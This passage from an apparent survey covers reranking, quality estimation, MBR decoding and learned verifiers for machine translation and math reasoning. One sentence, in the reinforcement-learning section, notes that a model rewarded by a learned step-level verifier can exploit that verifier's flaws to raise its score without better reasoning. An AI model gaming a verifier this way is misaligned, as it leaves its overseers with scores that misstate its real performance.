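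Their solution was to score the translations against references and set a cut-off, according to *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (Specia, Cancedda and colleagues, 2009). The scores were word error rate and NIST, a relative of BLEU. Depending on the experiment, the best 5% or 30% counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. Classifiers, some of them neural networks, then learned to predict these labels from 91 features without seeing the references. No feature was significantly more useful than the others, perhaps because many measured the same things.

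This way of getting labels takes little work, because a program can label any translation that has a reference. But the labels are only as good as the metric. Chris Quirk found in 2004 that 350 sentences labelled by hand gave better results than a larger set labelled automatically, although he tested only one translation system and one language pair.

In *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, Ueffing and Ney (2007) calculated the probability of single words with the same kind of sum over an N-best list or lattice that the speech researchers had used. This is harder in translation because the same word can appear in different positions. Suppose a list contains "we can do that" with probability 0.5, "we can do it" with 0.3 and "that we can do" with 0.2. The probability of "that" is 0.5 if it must be the fourth word and 0.7 if it can be anywhere. Ueffing and Ney compared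 several rules between these extremes. They also investigated using these probabilities to rescore candidates.

### From confidence to quality estimation

Specia and colleagues doubted that there was a clear line between good and bad translations. Professionals who correct machine translations also need an estimate of how much work each sentence will take, not just a yes-or-no label. The researchers therefore predicted a continuous score. On a scale from 1 to 4, where 1 meant complete retranslation, their predictions were typically off by 0.6 to 0.7 points.

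The most useful features included the length of the source sentence and the average number of possible translations for each of its words, but not the translation system's own overall score. Features of the source sentence help predict which sentences a system will translate badly, but they cannot help a reranker, because they are the same for every candidate on a list. A model can therefore estimate quality well and still choose poorly between two translations of the same sentence.

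The Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2012) was the first common test in the field, by then called quality estimation. The organisers provided English news sentences with Spanish translations from a single system. Three professional translators rated each translation from 1 (translate it again from scratch) to 5 (little or no editing needed), and participants had to predict the average rating. They could also rank the translations from best to worst. Each source sentence had only one translation, so the ranking tested whether participants could identify which sentences needed the most work, not whether they could choose the best of several candidate translations.

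Eleven teams took part in the 2012 quality estimation task, according to *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* (2012). The second edition, the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation's *Shared Task* (2013), added quality estimates for individual words, and the fifth *Shared Task* also covered phrases and whole documents.

Turchi (2010) found in *Machine translation evaluation versus quality estimation* that a learned quality estimate could agree with human judgements better than the usual metrics, even though those metrics used a reference translation. This held even when the training data came from other translation systems, languages and subjects.

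### Why the most probable translation is often a bad one

Neural networks replaced the older translation systems in the second half of the 2010s. They translated much better, but their probabilities were a poor way to identify the best translation.

In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search to find the model's most probable translation. The search starts with the probability of beam search's output as the score to beat, then explores other translations token by token. Each added token lowers a translation's probability, because it multiplies it by a number below 1, so the search can abandon a partial translation once its probability falls below that of the best complete one found so far. This method is too slow for everyday use, but it is guaranteed to find the most probable output.

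They ran it on 2,169 English sentences with a German translation model:

| Search | Most probable output missed | Length compared with reference | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest token at each step | 73.6% | 1.02 | 29.3 |
| Beam of ten | 57.7% | 1.00 | 30.3 |
| Exact | 0% | 0.06 | 2.1 |

For 51.8% of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. If a model gives each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7, the whole translation has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty output with a probability of 0.001 is more probable. Longer translations multiply more token probabilities, and the empty translation ranked first for nearly all sentences of more than 40 tokens. With a larger and more accurate model, it still ranked first for 25.8% of sentences.

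Setting a minimum length did not solve the problem. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence, many of the results were only slightly longer than that. Dividing the log probability by the length gave translations of about the right length, but exact search still scored lower than ordinary beam search on about half of the test set (36.4 BLEU against 37.0). Translation systems had been working well partly because their searches failed to find the translations with the highest model probability, which *Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2021) calls "arguably dismaying".

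In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) put much of the blame on the rule for choosing an output. They sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from models that translated between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala. On the test sentences, the samples together accounted for less than 10% of the model's probability on average, and for less than 1% with Nepali and Sinhala. For nearly half of the English–German sentences, all 1,000 samples were different.

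The model spread probability so thinly that the top translation was a poor guide to the rest. When the model's samples included the empty translation, it made up about one in 1,000 of them. As a whole, the samples matched human translations fairly well in length and word choice, and better than beam search outputs did.

Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which can use partial matches. They drew 30 samples and chose the one most similar to the others on average, measured by METEOR. The results below are METEOR scores on the test sentences, averaged over both directions of translation:

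| Languages paired with English | Beam search | Average sample | MBR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |

The gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks. It came entirely from translation into Nepali and Sinhala, while translation into English got slightly worse. The experiment also used METEOR both to choose translations and to score them. When Eikema and Aziz trained the models with label smoothing, a common technique that discourages extreme confidence in any one token, beam search scored 25.9, almost the same as MBR.

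The oracle column is the stronger evidence for selection, because thirty random samples usually included a translation better than beam search's, even though the average sample was much worse. The models could not identify these better translations by their own probabilities.

### Noisy-channel reranking

A second translation model was one possible source of better scores. In *Simple and Effective Noisy Channel Modeling for Neural Machine Translation*, Yee, Ng and colleagues (2019) revived the classical noisy channel approach using neural models. They combined the ordinary translation model's score with scores from a language model and a channel model, which gives the probability of the source sentence given the translation.

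Suppose that a system has to translate the German sentence "Er kam gestern nicht" ("He did not come yesterday"), and that two candidates have these log probabilities:

| Candidate | Translation model | Language model | Channel model |
|---|---|---|---|
| He did not come yesterday | −2.2 | −14.0 | −2.5 |
| He came yesterday | −2.0 | −11.0 | −7.0 |

The translation model gives a slightly higher score to the wrong candidate, "He came yesterday". Adding the language model widens the gap, because shorter sentences are usually more probable. The channel model, which translates in the opposite direction, gives the wrong candidate a lower score because nothing in it accounts for the German "nicht". With all three scores combined, the correct translation gets −18.7 and the wrong one −20.0.

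Using a channel model during the search takes a lot of computation. An ordinary translation model gives the probabilities of all possible next tokens in one run, but a channel model has to be run separately for each of the tens of thousands of tokens it considers. Rescoring a finished list of 50 translations takes only 50 runs.

The two extra models helped each other. These are BLEU scores for German–English news, on the data that Yee and colleagues used for tuning:

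| Scores used | 5 candidates | 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Translation model | 39.1 | 39.2 |
| + channel model | 39.7 | 40.5 |
| + language model | 40.0 | 40.7 |
| + both | 40.8 | 43.2 |

With 100 candidates, the channel model added 1.3 points and the language model 1.5, but together they added 4.0. Yee and colleagues think the channel model keeps the language model from rewarding fluent sentences that ignore the source. The language model also added new information because it was trained on 193 million English sentences without German translations.

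On separate test data with 50 candidates, the gains were 3.2 points for German–English, 2.1 for English–German and 1.2 for Chinese–English. Averaging the predictions of two ordinary translation models accounted for 0.8 points of the Chinese–English gain.

Yee and colleagues also tried using the channel model during the search, scoring only 50 partial translations at each step. This gave 36.2 BLEU on the German–English test, against 37.7 for reranking, though the comparison is not exact because the vocabularies differed slightly. A channel model must predict the whole source sentence, which it cannot do well from half a translation. In *Language Models not just for Pre-training*, Bhosale, Yee and colleagues (2020) later made this kind of search about as fast as using several ordinary models together.

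Facebook's entry in the 2019 news translation competition was a harder test of reranking, because the system was already very strong. Ng, Yee and colleagues (2019), in *Facebook FAIR's WMT19 News Translation Task Submission*, reranked lists of 50 candidate translations with weights tuned for BLEU. They already had systems for both directions of each language pair, so each could serve as the other's channel model. Reranking added 1.4 BLEU points for English–German, 1.5 for German–English, 0.9 for English–Russian and 1.2 for Russian–English.

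These gains are smaller than Yee and colleagues' for the two German directions. The Facebook systems had already learned from the same kind of untranslated news text that the language models used, which probably left less for reranking to add. Human judges ranked the entry first in all four directions and rated its English–German translations above those of human translators. But they judged complete systems, so their ratings do not show how much reranking contributed.

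*Facebook AI's WMT20 News Translation Task Submission* (2020) still used noisy-channel reranking to choose every translation. In *Facebook AI's WMT21 News Translation Task Submission*, Tran, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) also used it as the last step of their system, which they entered in 14 translation directions. The system came first in ten of them on automatic measures.

### Neural rerankers trained on quality scores

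The three models in a noisy-channel reranker are each trained to predict text rather than translation quality, and BLEU affects only the weights used to sum their scores. The next rerankers were trained to predict BLEU.

Bhattacharyya, Rooshenas and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-Based Reranking*, trained a network that gives each translation y of a source sentence x a single number, called its energy. Lower energy means a better translation. The energies define a new set of probabilities:

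P(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Σ exp(−E(x, y′))

where the sum runs over all possible translations y′. Nobody needs to compute the sum to use the reranker, since the candidate with the lowest energy is also the most probable. For training, the method draws samples from the translation model, scores them with BLEU against the reference, and adjusts the network so that samples with higher BLEU have lower energy.

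*Survey of Low-Resource Machine Translation* describes reranking with a learned quality score as an approximation to MAP decoding, which returns the most probable output, but with a different set of probabilities. MAP decoding works badly when the probabilities come from predicting text token by token. It makes more sense when they follow a quality score, because an empty translation has a BLEU score of zero and so gets high energy, and therefore low probability. According to Eikema and Aziz, using the reranking network to choose among 100 samples improved on beam search by up to 3 BLEU points.

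*Discriminative Reranking for Neural Machine Translation* (Lee, Auli and Ranzato, 2021) used a large transformer that takes the source sentence and a list of candidates as input. The model learns to predict the distribution of BLEU scores over the list, so its training resembles the list-wise softmax loss, with graded scores instead of one correct answer. It improved on beam search by up to 4 BLEU points, and combining it with noisy-channel scores helped further.

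Lee and colleagues published their paper in August 2021, about two months before the OpenAI verifier paper appeared. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had first posted theirs in September 2020. Their reranker and the verifier both take about a hundred samples from a generator, use known answers to label training examples, and train a second network to judge complete outputs. The translation reranker had less reliable labels to learn from, because BLEU can penalise a good translation, whereas a mathematics solution is either right or wrong.

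### Choosing with learned metrics

Researchers could reduce this problem by replacing BLEU with a metric trained on human ratings, such as COMET or BLEURT. Both are neural networks that can detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing.

A learned metric can be used to choose a translation in two ways. A quality estimation model reads the source and one candidate, so choosing among N candidates takes N scores. A metric that needs a reference can serve as the gain in MBR decoding, with the other samples used in place of human translations. This takes about N² scores, and each one now requires running a neural network.

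Bertsch and colleagues describe how Fernandes and colleagues combined quality estimation with MBR decoding in 2022. A quality estimation model first ranks all the candidates, and MBR decoding then chooses among the best. With 1,000 candidates, MBR decoding alone would need a million comparisons. Ranking them first and keeping 50 would need 1,000 quality scores and 2,500 comparisons. Eikema and Aziz published a similar method the same year, with a simple metric for the first round and a better, slower one for the second.

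Fernandes and colleagues compared the remaining candidates only with each other, so a translation that the first metric wrongly filtered out could not influence the final choice.

Freitag and colleagues also used neural metrics for MBR decoding in 2022. In a later study, they compared sampling methods and found that epsilon sampling gave the best results according to both metrics and human judges. Epsilon sampling excludes any token whose probability is below a fixed threshold and samples from the rest. This removes the very unlikely tokens that spoil many plain samples, while keeping more variety than beam search.

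Choosing translations by a metric also carries the metric's weaknesses into the output. For example, MBR decoding with COMET produced more mistakes in names and numbers because COMET was not sensitive enough to those mistakes.

### Training on selected translations

Generating and scoring many candidates for every sentence is slow. If the generator learns from the selected outputs, it may come to produce similar ones at its first attempt. The procedure has four steps:

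1. Generate several candidates for each input, including inputs that have no human answer.
2. Score the candidates and keep the best, or keep only those above some threshold.
3. Add the selected pairs to the training data.
4. Train the generator on the enlarged data, and repeat if it is still improving.

Speech researchers had a version of this in the 1990s. Weintraub and colleagues suggested adapting a recogniser to new recordings only where its confidence was high, so that it would not learn from its own mistakes. In 2007, Ueffing and Ney described confidence measures as widely used in unsupervised training, in which a recogniser learns from untranscribed recordings.

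In translation, the usual way to create extra training data was back-translation. To improve a German-to-English system, researchers use an English-to-German system to translate ordinary English text into German. The German may contain errors, but people wrote the English that the final system learns to produce. Training on machine translations from German to English is riskier because any errors are in the text that the system learns to imitate.

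Back-translation does not always benefit from selecting the best candidate. Ng and colleagues reranked their final translations but used random samples for their back-translated data. Random samples are more varied than the outputs of a search for the most probable translation, and variety may matter more than accuracy on the input side of the training data.

*Facebook AI's WAT19 Myanmar-English Translation Task Submission* (2019) instead used noisy-channel reranking, with lists of 50 candidates, whenever it generated translations, whether for training data in either direction or for the final output. After training on data that included reranked back-translations, the Myanmar-to-English system scored 32.5 BLEU with beam search and 35.2 with reranking. From English to Myanmar, the scores were 38.9 and 39.4.

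Training the generator on translations that the reranker had selected therefore did not make the reranker redundant, at least for translation into English. The reranker could still find better candidates than the generator's first choice.

### Large language models as translators

A large language model can translate when prompted, and the same selection methods work on its samples. *Model-Based Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and colleagues, 2023) tested a change to MBR decoding on prompted language models as well as on specialised translation systems.

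Ordinary sampling-based MBR decoding estimates an output's probability by counting how often it appears among the samples. Jinnai and colleagues instead use the model's actual probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. In their example, five samples contain three different sentences, which appear twice, twice and once, so counting gives them weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The model's probabilities for these sentences are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, which rescale to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

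The weights from counting needed about twice as many samples to match the model's probabilities equally well. The alternative to counting is most useful when all the samples are different, because counting then gives them all the same weight.

The new weights improved results on translation, summarisation and other tasks, except where the model's samples were poor. They also bring back the bias towards short outputs, because the model assigns higher probabilities to short sentences, so Jinnai and colleagues tested a version that gives longer outputs more weight. Bertsch and colleagues had found that a length correction made MBR decoding worse, but they had tested it with sample counts, which do not add this bias.

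By 2025, translation researchers were describing candidate selection in terms of test-time compute, the computation a model uses while answering rather than during training. *Investigating Test-Time Scaling with Reranking for Machine Translation*, for instance, weighed the number of candidates against the size of the model. Yee and colleagues had compared short and long candidate lists in 2019, but had not asked whether a larger translation model would have been a better use of the same computation.

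## How do language-model verifiers work?

A translation reranker can learn from BLEU because every training sentence comes with a human reference translation. A story has no such reference because it can continue in many good ways. In *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020) therefore trained a ranker on people's choices.

The system takes turns with a person in writing a story. Its generator is a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, tuned on stories from an internet forum. The generator samples several possible next sentences, and a ranker of the same size scores each one based on the story so far. Training uses the same list-wise softmax loss as parse reranking to raise the probability of the sentence that a person picked from ten.

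Paid online workers wrote 2,200 stories with the system. Each time the system took a turn, the workers chose from ten continuations, one of which was random words to catch people who weren't reading. Nichols and colleagues also made artificial choices from the forum stories, with the real next sentence as the right answer and nine later sentences as wrong ones.

On test stories, the ranker's top choice matched the person's choice 23.3% of the time, compared with 10% for a random pick. Matching is a strict test because several continuations may be equally good. Other workers found 62% of the ranker's choices acceptable, compared with 39.8% of the generator's samples overall. The 62% figure comes from only 100 choices and could be off by about ten points, but the gap between the two rates is about 22 points.

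### One model that writes and ranks equations

Labels are much easier to get in school mathematics, because a program can compare an answer with the known one. A month before OpenAI's verifier paper, Shen, Yin and colleagues (2021) used such labels in *Generate & Rank* to train a ranker for Math23K, a set of about 23,000 Chinese word problems. The output for each problem is an equation. For example, if 12 workers finish a project in 25 days, the number needed to finish it in 20 days is 25 × 12 / 20.

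A single network writes the equations and estimates whether a finished equation is right. Its loss is the sum of an ordinary language-modelling loss and a pointwise classification loss. Training works as follows:

1. Tune the network to write the correct equations.
2. Use beam search to produce ten equations for each training problem.
3. Make more equations by altering the correct one, for instance by changing a number, deleting an operation or swapping two terms.
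4. Calculate the result of every equation and label it right or wrong. (Swapping 25 and 12 in the example changes nothing, so the altered equation is still right.)
5. Train the network on writing and classifying together, and produce new equations after each pass through the data.

| Version | Accuracy on Math23K |
|---|---|
| Trained only to write equations | 80.8% |
| Trained on both tasks, without using the ranker to choose | 83.4% |
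| Separate generator and ranker | 83.2% |
| Trained on both tasks, with the ranker choosing | 85.4% |

Training on both tasks made the network better at writing equations, which accounted for more than half of the 4.6-point gain. Using the ranker to choose among the equations added the other 2 points.

The ranker needed plausible wrong examples to train on. When Shen and colleagues used equations drawn at random from other problems as the wrong examples, accuracy fell to 75.2%, well below the result with no ranker. The full method helped most with long equations, raising accuracy by 0.6 points on problems with one operation and 17.6 points on those with five, although only 3.4% of the problems were that long.

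### How OpenAI trained its verifier

Cobbe and colleagues used separate networks for the generator and the verifier, and the generator wrote out its reasoning in ordinary English. Their GSM8K dataset has 7,500 training problems and about 1,000 test problems. People wrote the problems and the worked solutions, which take two to eight steps.

The language models of 2021 rarely recovered from a mistake. Larger models made fewer mistakes, but accuracy improved slowly with size. Extrapolating from their results, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of the problems in one attempt. That is over 50,000 times as many as the 175 billion in GPT-3, their largest model.

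Their alternative has three stages:

1. Tune a generator on the worked solutions for two epochs (passes through the data).
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem, and label a solution correct if its final answer is right.
3. Train a verifier on these 750,000 labelled solutions for one epoch.

Training of the generator stops after two epochs to keep its samples varied. With more training, its accuracy in a single attempt continued to rise, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts fell sharply. The generator had become overconfident and kept producing nearly the same solution, which leaves a verifier few distinct candidates to choose from.

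The verifier starts as a copy of the generator. It makes a prediction after every token, using one spare token in its vocabulary to hold the number. For one solution, the loss is

loss = Σₜ (vₜ − c)² + language-modelling loss

where vₜ is the prediction after token t, and c is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every token in a solution has the same target. As with the 1997 confidence network for speech, squared error is lowest when the prediction equals a probability. So vₜ estimates the chance that a solution beginning this way will reach the right answer. If 40 sampled solutions share the same first line and ten of them end correctly, the best prediction after that line is 0.25. The prediction after the last token serves as the score for the whole solution.

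A verifier that made a single prediction at the end of the solution learned faster at first but soon began to overfit. Cobbe and colleagues think that predicting throughout the solution encourages the network to judge the reasoning instead of memorising answers. With dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, the single-prediction verifier reached about the same accuracy as the one that predicted throughout. Keeping the language-modelling loss also helped, while replacing squared error with cross-entropy (the pointwise logistic loss) made almost no difference.

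### What the verifier added

With a verifier choosing among 100 solutions, a 6-billion-parameter generator slightly outperformed the tuned 175-billion-parameter model working alone. Cobbe and colleagues compare this gain to making the model 30 times larger. However, computation per token is roughly proportional to model size, so writing and scoring 100 solutions with 6-billion-parameter networks takes about seven times as much computation as writing one with the large model.

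OpenAI reported that its best system scored 55% on a set of these problems, nearly twice the accuracy of a fine-tuned GPT-3 without a verifier. A small group of children aged nine to twelve scored 60% on the same set.

The verifier gave no benefit when the training set was small. All the correct solutions to a training problem end in the same number, so a verifier can lower its loss by memorising that number, which doesn't help it judge solutions to new problems. The larger verifier needed fewer training problems than the smaller one before it began to help.

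A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, probably in part because a large generator more often produces a correct solution for the verifier to choose. Cobbe and colleagues also suggest that the verifier may rely on fairly crude signs of a bad solution rather than checking it thoroughly, in which case making it larger would help little.

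Voting among the highest-scoring solutions improved accuracy further. With 100 samples, it worked best to let the top three to five solutions vote, and with 3,200, about the top 30. When the single highest-scoring solution was selected without a vote, accuracy fell as the number of samples rose above 400.

### Labels for each step

A solution can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. One GSM8K problem asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and still arrived at the correct answer, 12. A verifier trained on final-answer labels is trained to treat this as a good solution.

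At DeepMind, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared two kinds of verifier in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. An outcome verifier learns from final answers, as OpenAI's did, while a step-level verifier learns from people who mark the first serious mistake in each solution. Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they trained the step-level verifier starting from the outcome verifier. The generator had 70 billion parameters and produced 96 solutions per problem.

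| How the system chose | Wrong final answer | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Step-level verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |

Both verifiers did better than voting, but the data don't show which is better on reasoning. The outcome verifier's 4.4% reasoning error rate could be as low as 0.6% if a mistake counted only when both human raters saw it, or as high as 8.3% if one rater was enough.

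The outcome verifier's predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the network than working out the answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to the right number.

Bad reasoning often leads to the right answer on yes-or-no questions. Kawabata and Sugawara (2024), in *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation*, tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several facts. It answered 59% correctly, but GPT-4 judged the reasoning valid in only 19% of those correct solutions. Given five solutions, only one of them well reasoned, a verifier trained on final-answer labels picked that one 30% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Choosing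 better-reasoned solutions as the positive training examples raised this to 39%.

Uesato and colleagues added up the verifier scores of all the solutions that gave the same answer and chose the answer with the highest total. This reduced errors by about one point compared with choosing the single highest-scoring solution. They also let the system decline to answer when the score was low. Declining 30% of the problems lowered the step-level verifier's error rate on the rest from 14.1% to 2.7%. Declining in this way relies on the absolute scores that pointwise training provides.

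### Step labels at a larger scale

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a much clearer advantage for step labels. They worked at OpenAI with models built on GPT-4 and used MATH, a collection of competition problems much harder than GSM8K. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake. The verifier learned to predict these labels, and its score for a solution is the probability that every step is correct:

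score = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_k

A solution's score is the product of its step probabilities, so one doubtful step is enough to make the score low. For example, three steps with probabilities of 0.98, 0.95 and 0.40 give a score of 0.37. Multiplying also lowers the scores of long solutions, since ten steps at 0.97 each give only 0.74. Even so, the product worked better than using the lowest step probability as the score.

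To make the labelling more useful, Lightman and colleagues mostly showed people solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current verifier. Each contained at least one mistake that the verifier had missed. In a smaller experiment, labelling randomly chosen solutions required about 2.6 times as much data as this method.

The step-level verifier solved 78.2% of 500 test problems, choosing from as many as 1,860 solutions to each. The outcome verifier was only slightly better than majority voting, and the step-level verifier's lead over both grew with the number of samples. It also led on recent school science and mathematics exams:

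| How the system chose from 100 solutions | Calculus | All exams |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.0% | 61.3% |
| Outcome verifier | 68.9% | 63.8% |
| Step-level verifier | 86.7% | 72.9% |

The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues then trained smaller verifiers on identical solutions, with the large step-level verifier supplying the labels instead of people. The verifiers trained on step labels still did better, even when the outcome labels took account of faulty reasoning. Step labels show where a mistake is, while an outcome label shows only that the solution contains one. Lightman and colleagues attribute the near-tie in Uesato and colleagues' experiment to its small number of step labels.

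Collecting hundreds of thousands of human labels is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to produce labels automatically. One of the methods in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (2026) cuts a solution off after a given step, has a language model finish it eight times, and checks the results. If six of the eight succeed, the natural estimate for that step is 0.75.

This estimate measures something different from the human labels. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that those labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether it leads toward the solution. A correct step that leads to a dead end would get a low estimate, while a mistake that the model usually corrects would get a high one. The estimate is close to what Cobbe and colleagues' verifier predicted after each token.

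### Verifiers in self-improvement loops

Language models can also improve by training on their own best outputs, as translation systems did. For problems with known answers, this usually means keeping only the correct solutions.

Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used the wrong solutions to train a verifier. They paired correct and incorrect solutions to the same problem and applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a language model on preferred and rejected outputs. Here V is the verifier and G is the model it starts from:

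r(x, y) = β log(V(y | x) / G(y | x))

loss = −log σ(r(x, correct) − r(x, incorrect))

The function σ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and β is a constant. The loss is the pairwise logistic loss of the older rerankers, except that a solution's score is now how much more probable it is under V than under G. Once trained, the verifier ranks solutions by their probability under V. It soon becomes worse at writing solutions while improving at ranking them.

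Hosseini and colleagues ran three rounds of 16 solutions per problem, using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Accuracy was 6 to 17 points higher on mathematics and 4 to 12 points higher on programming than with earlier self-improvement and verification methods. Three rounds also worked better than one round of 48 solutions per problem, presumably because the improved generators made mistakes that were harder to detect.

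The comparison may overstate the new verifier's advantage. On GSM8K, the verifier that Hosseini and colleagues trained in Cobbe and colleagues' style stopped benefiting from extra candidates after four, while the original kept benefiting up to 400. Hosseini and colleagues trained their version by adjusting only a small set of added parameters, which may not have suited that method.

They also tried using the verifier to select the best of the correct solutions for the next round of training. This brought little improvement on the programming task where they tested it.

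One practical contribution was a steadier way to measure accuracy. Drawing k solutions, picking the top one and repeating gives noisy results. Hosseini and colleagues instead draw a larger set of N solutions once, rank them by score, and calculate how often the top solution in a random subset of k would be right:

best-of-k = Σᵢ cᵢ × C(N − i, k − 1) / C(N, k)

Here cᵢ is 1 if the solution ranked i-th is correct and 0 if not, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If four ranked solutions are wrong, right, right and wrong, in that order, best-of-2 accuracy is (2 + 1) / 6, or 50%.

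### Verifiers that write a critique

The verifiers described so far produce a score without explaining it. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to check a solution in writing before scoring it. The model comments on each step, then answers "Yes" or "No" when asked whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability it gives to "Yes", averaged over 32 separately sampled critiques so that an error in one has less effect.

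In one GSM8K problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both. The solution gave a total of $8 because it overlooked the word "each". A conventional verifier scored the solution 0.999. With critiques that gave the correct total of $16, the score was 0.0015.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model, rather than people, to write the training critiques. They gave the model a correct reference solution and kept the critiques with the right verdict. The trained verifier works without a reference solution.

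A 9-billion-parameter verifier raised the share of GSM8K problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. Much of that gain comes from choosing among several solutions, which conventional verifiers also do, but verifying with critiques worked better than conventional verifiers on the same solutions. The same verifier, trained only on school problems, also raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6%.

### Verifiers and reinforcement learning

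Language models now learn to reason largely through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model writes several solutions, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-consistency, self-improvement loops, and Cobbe and colleagues' verifier among the precursors of this method.

An exact check is more reliable than a learned score, so ordinary programs, such as answer checkers, software tests and proof checkers, now do much of the judging of solutions during training. The resulting models reason at length and can go back to correct a mistake, which the generators of 2021 rarely did.

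Checking only the final answer can still miss errors in the reasoning. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on whether its final answers were correct, without worked solutions, made at least one reasoning error in 12.4% of the problems it answered correctly, even when an outcome verifier chose the output. The figure was 5.5% when the verifier's scores guided the training. But *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model rewarded directly by a learned step-level verifier can exploit the verifier's flaws and raise its score without reasoning any better.

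Many useful tasks also have no simple answer to check. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) notes that this kind of training had mostly covered mathematics, code and logic puzzles, and extends it to other subjects by using a language model to compare each response with a reference answer. Because this verifier needs a reference answer, it can be used to train a model but not to choose among solutions to a new problem.

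Choosing is still difficult. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports how accuracy on GSM8K depends on the verifier when a 1-billion-parameter model writes 32 solutions:

| How the system chose | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| Verifier with 10% of its verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
| Verifier with 30% reversed | 28.7% |
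| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |

A verifier that is right 70% of the time is much worse than a simple vote, because correct solutions are often rare. Suppose 3 of 32 solutions are correct. If the verifier gets 10% of its verdicts wrong, it accepts on average 2.7 correct solutions and 2.9 wrong ones, so a random pick from those is right about half the time. If it gets 30% wrong, it accepts 2.1 correct solutions and 8.7 wrong ones, and a random pick is right less than a fifth of the time.

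A good learned verifier can still beat voting by a wide margin. In the puzzle *Countdown*, the player combines given numbers to reach a target. On puzzles where 32 samples included both right and wrong solutions, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reduced the error rate from 24.7% with majority voting to 3.1% with a learned verifier.

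Step-level verifiers are still improving. On a test of finding mistakes and recognising correct solutions, the new verifier in *SPRM* (2026) scores 60.0, against 55.0 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on Lightman and colleagues' labels. The older model located the mistake in 53% of flawed GSM8K solutions but in only 27% of flawed solutions to olympiad-level problems. Developers can also use step scores to repair a solution. *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* finds the lowest-scoring step and has the generator rewrite the solution from that step onward.

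Newer verifiers increasingly judge actions as well as written solutions. *Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) finds that agents working on long computer tasks often produce a better attempt than the one the system submits, so the remaining room for improvement is in choosing among attempts. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses agents to verify attempts as well as make them, and picks the best attempt more accurately than the previous best method on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks.

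In robotics, *DiVeR* (2026) applies best-of-N to movements. A model generates several short movement sequences from the current camera image and instruction, and a learned verifier chooses one.

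## How much can selection gain, and when does it start choosing worse outputs?

Adding candidates to a list never lowers its coverage, because any correct candidate already on the list stays there. But the reranker may return a worse candidate if its score no longer tracks quality among the added candidates, especially the ones it scores highest.

### The 2003 workshop

*Syntax for Statistical Machine Translation* (Och, Gildea and colleagues, 2004) describes a six-week project at Johns Hopkins University in the summer of 2003, in which a team of thirteen tried to make machine translations more grammatical. The team started from the Chinese–English system that had done best in the US government's two latest evaluations, but that system still produced sentences such as "Indonesia that oppose the presence of foreign troops."

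The system supplied 1,000 candidates for each of 878 test sentences. The team wrote more than 450 features to rescore them, ranging from a count of unmatched brackets to models that align the parse trees of the Chinese and English sentences. They set the feature weights with minimum error rate training.

The only feature that significantly improved BLEU by itself was the simplest of the word-by-word translation models from 1993. It raised the score from 31.6 to 32.5, probably because it penalised candidates that left out content words. No grammatical feature produced a significant gain by itself. Computing one of them for less than 30% of the sentences took about five days on ten processors. Adding the most useful features one at a time raised BLEU to 32.9, and then adding minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding raised it to 33.2.

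That is a small gain for 450 features. Och and colleagues suspected that their tuning overfitted when there were many weights, and that BLEU was not sensitive enough to reflect the grammatical improvements they wanted. The lists might also have contained few better translations, so the team calculated oracle scores in two ways to check.

### Two oracles

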